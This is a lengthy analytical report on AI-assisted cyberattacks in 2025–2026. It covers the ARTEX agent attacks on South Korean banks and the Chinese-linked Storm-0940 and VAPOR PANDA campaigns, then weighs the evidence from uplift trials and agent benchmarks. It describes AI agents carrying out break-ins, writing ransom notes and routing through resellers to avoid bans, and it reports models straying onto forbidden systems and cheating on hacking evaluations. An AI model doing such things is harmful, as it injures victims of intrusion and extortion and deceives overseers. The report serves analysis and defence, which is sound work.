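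KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank reported far smaller losses, affecting 119 and 89 customers. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) says Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 affected customers. By 6 October, Smalley put the total at no fewer than 68,000 people and seven institutions. Shinhan and Yegaram accounted for about 96% of the people affected. Most of the loss came from a few badly exposed systems, as it did with the Seoul ring's alleged victims.

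On 5 October, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reported that seven firms and more than 67,000 people had been affected. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, with about 100,000 people exposed, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). More than one attacker may have been responsible.

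President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation on 4 October to cover public agencies as well as banks and finance companies. Two days later he promised money and staff to limit the damage, and the National Office of Investigation, a national police body, announced a team of 28 investigators. By then, the financial authorities had found 33 network addresses behind the hacks, linked to at least 12 countries, though one person renting many servers may have used them all.

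The authorities also considered easing the rules on network separation, Lee reported on 8 October. These rules keep a bank's internal systems apart from the internet, which makes it harder for outsiders to reach customer accounts but also makes it harder for the bank to use AI services that run on another company's servers. A security team that wants such a service to read its logs or search its code for weaknesses has to send the data outside the bank. Easing the rules would let banks defend themselves with better AI, but it would also create new connections that need to be secured.

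This might not have stopped the attacks. Moon writes that the intruder entered several firms through supporting systems used by employees or loan brokers, and left the core banking platforms alone. Coker reports that the intruder got into one bank through a service for checking the progress of loans and into another through a mobile system for staff. Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike division that investigated the attacks, told Moon that firms which tested only their central banking system had left their other systems exposed. Regular testing of the supporting systems would have been a cheaper remedy than new AI defences.

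### What the bank attacker left on open servers

The main technical account of the bank attacks is CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security company published on 7 October. Coker explains how CrowdStrike's researchers got their evidence. They linked the attacks to one network address, where they found a copy of ARTEX and a folder that anyone on the internet could open. The folder held a document in Chinese instructing a language model how to conduct a penetration test. The document contained a second address, in Hong Kong, where the researchers found more open folders with ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories and the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions.

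ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The attacker also ran additional Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, an American model. Claude Code is made by Anthropic but can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) adds that the published findings do not identify the model used in the remaining sessions. News stories that say the attacker "used Claude" may therefore be accurate for only some of the requests.

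CrowdStrike also thought the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. This would make it harder for the model's maker to find and block the user, since the requests would arrive under the reseller's account. Anthropic and the South Korean police did not answer Reuters's requests for comment. The Reuters story quotes nobody from the companies behind DeepSeek, GLM or Grok.

CrowdStrike's tentative profile of the attacker as a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong depends heavily on a Claude Code session in which the user asked for a security researcher's résumé. The user supplied an age, an education, a Telegram account and a home town, which CrowdStrike judged were probably the attacker's own. People usually request their own résumés, but this one could have been for a friend or an invented identity, which a hacker has more reason than most to want. A man who answered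 a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" even in the broader description of the attacker as a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based the language part on the attacker's use of a Chinese-developed tool and prompts written in Chinese. The choice of tool is weak evidence, because police say that A, who lived in Seoul, was using the same one in the same weeks. The prompts are better evidence, although the attacker could have copied the long instruction document. Lee reported that South Korean police had not determined whether they were looking for one person or a group.

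The user asked where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data and looked for Telegram groups that trade in it, which suggests a financial motive. Bot Mutiny, citing the technology site BleepingComputer, reports that the records showed no specific plan to make money. Both findings could be true if the attacker stole the data before considering what to do with it. The Seoul ring may have had a similar problem.

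Meyers's conclusions from the bank case match both claims Seoul police later made about A. He told reporters on 8 October that AI had let one person attack many organisations in a very short time. Two weeks later, when Moon asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." He said the tools had found and exploited weaknesses in websites, which once took specialist knowledge.

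The session histories support the first conclusion well, as they record one operation working through a series of targets. They support the second less well, because a log of a user's requests can't show what the user could have done unaided. An expert who chose to hand everything to an agent would leave fairly similar records to a beginner who had to. Beginners tend to reveal their inexperience by asking what a basic term means or by failing to notice that the agent has gone wrong, and CrowdStrike's researchers may have seen such signs. But they had no work history to check their impression against, and the one biographical document they found was the résumé of a security researcher.

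Meyers also told Moon that "no security and poor hygiene" on the systems had allowed the attack to succeed.

### Two campaigns linked to China

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) followed on 21 October. It concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that since September the group had used ARTEX against the cloud systems of hundreds of organisations, in fields from defence to energy. Most of the attempts failed, but some of the successful ones took less than three hours from the first targeting to privileged access, the kind an administrator has.

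One victim was ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that run other firms' computer systems. An intruder who breaks into such a supplier can sometimes reach its customers' systems too. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive agreed that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared to be responsible, citing Microsoft's analysis and evidence available to ConnectWise. His statement supports Microsoft's view of who was responsible, but the evidence on what ARTEX contributed comes from Microsoft.

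The group reached more than 2,250 tenants, or separate customer accounts in Microsoft's cloud, at a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. That rate is the most widely repeated figure from the case, but it is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because simple scripts have been able to try logins at great speed for decades. The three-hour figure is a better measure, because getting from a first probe to an administrator's powers usually requires a series of decisions. Microsoft, like Kim Myung-joo, pointed out that agents work around the clock. In a passage quoted by Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, it added that they can try several routes at once.

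CrowdStrike published its second report, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, on 29 October 2026. VAPOR PANDA is the company's name for a spying group that it links to China. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies.

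Accounts of how many break-ins succeeded differ widely. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives about 140, based on CrowdStrike telling him that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or cases with evidence for "moderate confidence" of a successful intrusion. The success rate is thus between 4.5% and 70%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed cases are counted as successful.

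The controller sometimes exposed its own files, including transcripts of the agents at work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The transcripts show a person directing the agents. Zorz writes that the operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points and, in an attack on a Greek government body, gave the agent old stolen material, some of it from 2022. The agent did a great deal of work with this material, but the operator had known that it existed and might still be useful.

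The attacks mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. Much of that was probably repetition, since an agent tends to send the model its notes again at each step. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, the bill would be $140. That is a small sum for stealing a ministry's secrets, but it is more than half of the 300,000 won that the Seoul ring is known to have earned, though breaking into a golf club would presumably take far fewer tokens.

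Meyers told Kapko that an intruder typing by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, at least a 37-fold difference. Unit 42 measured about half that in another attack, where the time between commands fell 17-fold. Much of the disagreement comes from the figures for human speed. Unit 42 put the time between a person's commands at 23.9 seconds, which would mean about 150 commands an hour if the person never paused.

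### Whether the reports describe the same attackers

Kapko states that the VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 campaigns are separate. CrowdStrike also treated Microsoft's findings as separate activity, and took them as a sign that ARTEX was spreading among China-linked groups. The two names could in principle have referred to one group, since CrowdStrike and Microsoft name hacking groups differently, and both groups are reportedly Chinese, have been active since 2021 and have targeted governments. The bank attacker is a third case, and CrowdStrike has not attributed those attacks to any group it has named.

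The Seoul ring makes a fourth:

| User of ARTEX | Period | Targets | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, according to Seoul police | 31 August to 13 October | South Korean businesses, hospitals and schools | Extortion |
| Unidentified bank attacker | Late September to early October | South Korean financial firms | Probably selling data |
| Storm-0940 | From September | Hundreds of organisations around the world | Access and data collection, in line with Chinese state interests |
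| VAPOR PANDA | From 17 October | More than 200 organisations, many of them governments | Espionage |

Police have not reported a link between A's case and the bank attacks, although the dates would allow one. The banks lost their data during the period when A allegedly used AI, and police did not search his home until 13 October. Police had good reason to mention a link if they had found one, because they announced his capture as the first of its kind in South Korea less than four weeks after Shinhan's disclosure. CrowdStrike's profile does not fit him either, though the profile may be unreliable. The Korea Times's summary of the arrests mentions the bank attacks only as a reason for the authorities' wider alarm about AI-assisted crime.

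Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use is weak evidence that attackers are connected. Microsoft had counted six groups using it by late November and names them in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). Faisal describes four as linked to China and two to North Korea. One of the six, Storm-3358, is after money and began attacking financial organisations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). This activity resembles the Korean bank attacks, but those had started by late September.

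Police have not named A's coding agent or the language model behind his copy of ARTEX, and the other cases don't show which ones he used. The bank attacker chose DeepSeek and Claude Code, but A may have chosen something else, since ARTEX works with many models. This limits how far measurements from one case can be applied to the other. A stronger model might have let A give vaguer instructions, whereas he would have had to rely more on his three years of experience if the model was weaker.

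### How far to trust the logs

Session histories are better evidence of what AI did than anything police have released about A. They record the requests and the actions that followed, and they were not written to persuade reporters. In the bank case, there is also some support from outside CrowdStrike. Smalley's article of 6 October, the day before the company published its findings, reported that South Korean officials had said they believed the attacker used ARTEX.

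CrowdStrike recovered both sets of files because the attackers had left them where outsiders could read them. Careful hackers do not do this, and they may use AI differently, perhaps for a few hard steps rather than whole intrusions. If careless attackers also tend to be inexperienced, the files from exposed servers will make typical ARTEX users seem more dependent on the tool than they are. The files also leave out attackers who tried ARTEX, got nowhere and gave up. Microsoft did report that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed.

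The companies that investigated the attacks also have products to sell. Four days after its November overview of ARTEX, Microsoft published *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026), which recommends one of its own products against the tool. CrowdStrike announced an expansion of its threat-hunting service the day after its report on VAPOR PANDA. Neither company gains much from inventing attacks that customers and rivals could check, but both gain from choosing the more alarming of two accurate numbers, such as 140 victims rather than nine. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report on VAPOR PANDA nor BleepingComputer's article about it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

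Meyers also told Kapko that attacks using AI agents had risen from about 45 in September to 126 in October, with the month not yet over. Some of that rise may reflect CrowdStrike getting better at spotting them, since finding one exposed ARTEX server makes the next much quicker to recognise.

None of these reports measures what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. The VAPOR PANDA case comes closest to such a comparison, because CrowdStrike had followed the group before it adopted AI tools. Zorz writes that the group's list of targets grew once it had ARTEX. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German article on the findings, says the tool's likely purpose was to gain more access in less time, without changing the mission. Police describe A in similar terms, as an experienced intruder who did more of the same kind of work.

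A's alleged rate with the AI tools was about 1.4 break-ins a day, which would have been strange for one man in 2025 but looks fairly ordinary next to the other ARTEX attacks in the autumn of 2026. VAPOR PANDA, an espionage group, managed 0.8 a day if only its nine confirmed victims are counted, and nearly 13 a day if the count is 140. The group probably had more people than A, but it was attacking foreign ministries and defence companies, which should be harder to break into than golf clubs and private academies.

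## AI-assisted hacking cases in other countries

Investigators know most ARTEX users only through the files they left behind, which contain little information about their training or income. Police in Japan have arrested several teenagers accused of hacking with a chatbot's help. The American companies Anthropic and Amazon have also described attackers who used AI to break into many systems while working alone or almost alone. These cases help show which parts of the Seoul case are new.

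### Teenagers arrested in Japan

In early 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over fake contracts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile, according to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025). The boys allegedly bought other people's IDs and passwords online, then used ChatGPT to develop a program that opened contracts in those people's names. They allegedly sold at least 2,500 contracts for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000).

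That is more than 200 times the Seoul ring's known earnings. The boys charged only about 3,000 yen per contract, but their customers wanted to buy, while the Seoul ring had to frighten companies into paying.

The next Japanese case involved an amount of data much closer to that in the Seoul case. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. He allegedly used a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of membership data, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). Police had not confirmed any misuse of the data. In July 2026, they arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old company employee who had still been at school at the time of the attack. He denied parts of the allegations, and the first suspect was by then in a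 juvenile court hearing, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

Also in July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. He had allegedly sent its servers false commands that cancelled 46,812 accounts. According to Hiru News, he said he had written the cancellation code himself, found it ran slowly, asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in a different programming language.

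If this is true, he could already carry out the attack and used AI to make it faster, much as police describe A, the alleged ringleader in Seoul. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, accurately states that the student used ChatGPT to help create a malicious program, but a reader could easily conclude that he couldn't have carried out the attack without it.

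In all three Japanese cases, the suspects used AI to help write a program, then ran it. ARTEX, as Seoul police describe it, is more capable because it can choose and carry out the steps of a break-in itself.

### Lone attackers described by companies

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the closest foreign match for the Seoul scheme. In about a month, one person used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for data extortion against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent searched for exposed systems, helped break into them and sorted the stolen data.

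Claude Code also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited the regulations of each victim's industry. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Four payments of the lowest amount would have exceeded the total the Seoul ring demanded from its 38 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts, but does not report whether any victims paid or mention any arrests.

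Anthropic does not describe the operator's training either, but the operator had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which suggests some knowledge of how break-ins work. Claude Code still made many of the decisions, including how to enter a network and which data to take.

In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker seeking money had used several commercial AI services in every phase of a hacking campaign. Its investigators found that the attacker had "limited technical capabilities", in the words of Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*. Between 11 January and 18 February, the campaign compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

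That is about 15 devices a day, but the targets were poorly protected. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as saying that the attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, without using any flaw in the firewalls. Compared with A's record, this is better evidence that AI can help someone with little skill, though only against targets this poorly protected. Amazon believed the attacker was an individual or a small group, according to eSecurity Planet's *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit*.

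Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (June 2026) described a beginner who broke into 14 companies while AI agents did the routine work. In October 2026, researchers estimated that a hacker spent about $5,000 using AI agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) puts the cost at $50 a site.

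At $50 each, A's roughly 60 break-ins would have cost about $3,000, or 13 times the ring's known income. But he used different tools and may have paid much less.

### How the Seoul case compares

| Case | Offender's known background | What the AI did | Victims | Money made | Outcome, and who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2026 | Three years as a penetration tester | Helped carry out break-ins | About 60 organisations in the AI period | 300,000 won (about $230) over the whole scheme | Seven suspects caught; Seoul police |
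| Rakuten Mobile, 2025 | Three schoolboys | Helped write a program that opened contracts | One phone company, at least 2,500 contracts | About $50,000 | Three arrests; Japanese police and media, via AFP |
| Kaikatsu Club, 2025 | High-school student | Helped write a program that took data | One company, 7.25 million sets of data | Not reported | Two arrests; investigators, via Jiji Press |
| Bandai Channel, 2025 | Schoolboy who could write the code himself | Helped make his program faster | One company, 46,812 accounts | Not reported | One arrest; police sources, via Hiru News |
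| Claude Code extortion, 2025 | Unknown, but supplied methods | Break-ins, data analysis and ransom notes | At least 17 organisations | Not reported | Accounts banned; Anthropic |
| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Limited skill | Helped in every phase | More than 600 devices | Not reported | Campaign made public; Amazon |

The victim counts are hard to compare because each source counts something different. One organisation may own several firewalls, and one break-in can expose many organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into a single software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A entered more than twice as many organisations per day as the Claude Code extortionist, but the extortionist's victims included harder targets, such as a defence contractor and a financial institution.

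By the time of the Seoul case, it was no longer unusual for one person to reach dozens of victims. Anthropic had concluded from the Claude Code case that one person with AI could do the work of a whole group, fourteen months before the Seoul police reached the same conclusion.

A's apparent reliance on ordinary weaknesses is typical too. Anthropic's 2026 report found that the attackers it covered, from Russian spies to a lone political activist, mostly used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. But the activist also used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, on at least four sites. Police have not described A doing anything comparable.

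Anthropic's explanation for the choice of victims is that AI reduces the labour and skill each attack needs but leaves the possible payoff much the same, so targets that were once not worth the trouble become worth attacking. Golf clubs and private academies fit this explanation well. However, the Seoul ring's income shows that a small business may be easy to break into and still not worth extorting.

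The Seoul ring pressured victims in an old-fashioned way, with five people making threats by phone and text message. A year earlier, the Claude Code extortionist had an agent prepare each victim's ransom note. Callers might seem more threatening than a note, but they also gave police more people to catch. In another case, described in Anthropic's 2026 report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to force a payment.

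It is harder to tell whether the Seoul ring's tiny income sets it apart from the other cases. The ring made far less than the boys in the Rakuten case allegedly did, but nobody has published what the Claude Code extortionist or the firewall attacker made, and either could have earned nothing.

The suspects arrested in Seoul and in the three Japanese cases lived in the same country as the companies they allegedly attacked, so police could search a home or question a suspect without asking a foreign government for help. By contrast, the Claude Code extortionist attacked organisations internationally, and the firewall attacker reached 55 countries. Police found A despite his use of AI, but he might have been much harder to catch if he had attacked Korean golf clubs from abroad.

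Even a domestic investigation can be slow compared with an attack of this kind. Tokyo police arrested the Bandai Channel suspect eight months after the accounts disappeared. At A's alleged pace in September and October, a hacker could break into more than 300 organisations in eight months.

### What was "first" about the Seoul arrests

Police claimed only that this was the first time anyone in South Korea had caught a suspect for large-scale hacking with generative AI. 유 includes all of these qualifications in the article's summary. 何's headline, in translation, describes the case as South Korea's first solved case of AI-assisted hacking, and "large-scale" appears only in the text below it.

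The claim covers only "large-scale" cases, so it would still be true if Korean police had earlier caught someone who used a chatbot in a small attack. Police have not said how large a case has to be to count. They also might not know about every earlier case, since a detective investigating an ordinary hack in 2024 may have had no reason to check whether the suspect had asked a chatbot for help.

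The arrests were not the first of their kind in the world, and Seoul police did not claim they were. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man for allegedly using generative AI to create a virus that could lock files and demand a ransom. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that this was believed to be Japan's first such case. It concerned making a virus rather than breaking into a company. The Kaikatsu Club arrest is a stronger precedent, because the suspect allegedly used AI to steal almost nine-tenths as many records as the Seoul ring, and police caught him more than ten months before A was caught. The two cases are similar in scale by number of records but not by number of organisations, since he had only one victim.

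Headlines also made it unclear how much of the theft involved AI. Those of 유 and Parzl (2026) both attribute the theft of all 8.2 million records to AI. Parzl's, *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar*, says that an "AI hacker" took them for only $210. But about 30 of the 90 break-ins came before A allegedly began using the AI tools, and police have not published how many records he took in each period. The timing of a single break-in at an insurance seller or funeral-plan company could shift more than a million records from one period to the other.

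Smalley called the attacks on South Korean banks the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Anthropic's 2025 report makes that doubtful, since the Claude Code extortionist's victims included a financial institution. A's alleged use of AI also began about a month before the bank breaches came to light, although the public learned of the breaches first.

The first arrest is a poor indicator of when this kind of crime began. Korean police solved only 22.8% of hacking cases from 2020 to 2025, according to 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026), so earlier hackers who used AI may have escaped arrest.

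### Why the known cases may be unusual

The use of AI in a hack usually comes to light because the attacker is careless, the company that provides the model notices, or police examine a suspect's computer. People outside an investigation can rarely tell from the attack alone. ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026), which covers a run of Japanese breaches, cites an expert who says that outsiders cannot establish whether AI played a part in any particular incident, but thinks it would be unnatural to assume that it had not.

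The known hackers who use AI are probably less skilled than the rest because careless hackers are easier to find, as with the exposed ARTEX servers. Fadilpašić writes that the beginner who breached 14 companies left "gaping holes" in his work. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 hackers using AI are careful and 20 are careless, and that investigators find 5% of the careful ones and half of the careless ones. They would find four careful hackers and ten careless ones, so careless hackers would make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all hackers using AI.

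A careless mistake does not necessarily mean that a hacker is inexperienced. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys, but he left one of his own server addresses exposed.

Model providers miss different information. Anthropic can monitor Claude for misuse, but it cannot see hackers who use DeepSeek or run a model on a private computer. It also sees more of the break-in than of any ransom payment, which may leave no trace in a conversation with Claude. Banning an account may also stop a scheme before anyone pays.

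Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. This selection favours attackers who reached many victims or did something new, so a reader could easily overestimate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed.

The published cases may also lag behind the technology. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models in the period to August 2026, and all the hacking cases it described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company says its safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce the model's ability to help with harmful hacking. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

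Police cases over-represent offenders who live within reach of the police and leave evidence at home. But they can include people whose hacking earned almost nothing, such as a ring that made 300,000 won, which an AI company might have left out of a report on its most striking examples.

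## Controlled tests of how much AI helps an attacker

Arrests and company reports cannot show what the same attackers would have managed without AI. Researchers can test this by setting two similar groups of people the same hacking task and giving AI to only one group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, call such experiments human uplift studies. As in a drug trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so talent and experience should spread about evenly between the groups, and a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. The police case only allows a comparison of A, the alleged ringleader, with himself a few months earlier.

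In other tests, an AI agent works without a human user. Researchers have it attack a practice network, or a real one whose owner has agreed, and record how far it gets, sometimes alongside human professionals doing the same job. These tests show what a tool like ARTEX might do for a user who contributes very little. They don't measure uplift, because nobody does the task both with and without AI.

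### Experienced testers with and without AI

The trial most similar to the Seoul case appeared in November 2026. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience, matched them into 20 pairs by background, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. In each group, 13 of the 20 people had at least a sustained record of independent testing, roughly the background police ascribe to A.

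Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network, which had an internet-facing outer zone and three internal zones behind a firewall. The AI group used Claude Code running on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The Korean bank attacker used both products, though not necessarily together. The researchers also had the same agent attack the network on its own.

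| Measure | 20 testers with AI | 20 testers without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Weaknesses found, median | 14 | 2 | – |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Strayed onto forbidden systems | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

Reaching the internal network is the most useful measure here, because an intruder needs a way in more than a long list of weaknesses. AI made this 4.3 times as common, though with only 20 people in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 13. A's pace of break-ins rose about 16-fold. The first figure measures success within eight hours, while the second measures break-ins per calendar day. But if AI gave A a similar boost, longer hours, easier targets or several attacks at once would have to explain the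 remaining factor of nearly four.

The trial may also have set a harder task than the Seoul thefts required. All 40 participants got a foothold in the outer zone, with or without AI. If a golf club keeps its membership database on the same server as its website, a thief may never need to get past that zone. AI could still have helped participants get into the outer zone sooner, but Yu and colleagues do not report how long it took.

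The unaided testers all got that far within a working day, which makes A's first year look even slower, since he allegedly averaged one victim every 12 days. The practice network had many weaknesses (the participants and the agent found 128 different ones), but the contrast still supports the suspicion that A was hacking only part time before September.

Working alone, the agent found more weaknesses than the average person in either group, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on one web application without success. At least one participant saw an agent stall on the same application, moved it to another, and reached the internal network. In another run, the agent reported that it had exhausted its options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it found a way in. A different participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

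Such decisions depend on the user's judgement, which helps explain why people with the same AI got such different results. Two participants used about the same amount of computing, but one stepped in 83 times and scored 135, while the other stepped in 14 times and scored 12. Some of those interventions may have resulted from success rather than caused it, because a run that goes well gives a person more to direct. A tester without AI got the highest score in the trial, 158.

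The AI cost about 5% of the $150 that each participant received, or roughly $7.50 for a day's work. At that price, 60 break-ins would have cost A about $450, nearly twice the ring's known income.

### Beginners with chatbots, then agents without beginners

Yu and colleagues tested no beginners, but the research organisation RAND included them in a trial commissioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND asked 157 people of different skill levels to carry out three complete attacks on practice systems, and let half of them use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

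AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without it, and chance could explain most of the gaps between the groups. Half of those with AI got at least one refusal from a model, which may have held some of them back.

These results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's models of early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. A novice using a chatbot must carry out its advice, notice what went wrong and ask again. A coding agent does most of that itself, so the retest is a better guide to the Seoul case than the original trial.

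Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now do what novices and technically trained people could not do in 2025. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and no novice took part. They sometimes had to deal with a hung process, which a beginner might not have recognised. One model also saved time by building on another model's earlier progress against the same target.

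There is still little direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after hackers' slang for beginners who rely on other people's tools, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple attacks. Those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. That is a real gain, but far short of carrying out a campaign against dozens of companies.

### Agents beside professionals and on practice networks

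*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, spent about ten hours looking for weaknesses. The researchers gave the same job to several AI agents, including one they had built, ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS is unrelated to ARTEX but has a similar design, with a supervising agent that hands out work to others.

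The better of two ARTEMIS versions found nine genuine weaknesses and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The winner had studied the network's public side at length before the test began, so the ranking might have been different if everyone had started with the same preparation. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

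Most of the other agents did badly, even with equally good models. GPT-5 outscored half the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none inside a third tool. The software that divides up the work and keeps track of it can therefore matter as much as the model. This makes it more plausible that A's switch to ARTEX changed his results, even if he could already consult a chatbot before then.

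ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals did. About 18% of the better version's reports and 45% of the other's were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. Similarly, assessors in the study by Yu and colleagues rejected a quarter of the findings that AI users submitted. A criminal who acts on a false report loses only time, while a professional has to answer to a client for it, so scores that penalise false alarms probably understate how useful these tools are to criminals.

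Researchers can use practice networks to test each new model on the same attack. AISI's best-known one, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with the same amount of computing, the average model run completed 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. Two months later, a model completed all 32 steps.

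AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models beat the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

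An error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards in the public version. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out after A's arrest, so the result is a better guide to what hackers may be able to do next than to what A did. Scores on such tests also need some caution because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

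The Last Ones also starts with the attacker already having access to the network. It mainly tests how well a model moves from one machine to the next, whereas the Seoul ring may have taken its smaller victims' data from the first system it broke into.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the company can no longer watch for misuse or ban users. ARTEX works with such open-weight models, so a hacker has at least their level of ability available, and no one can cut off access to it.

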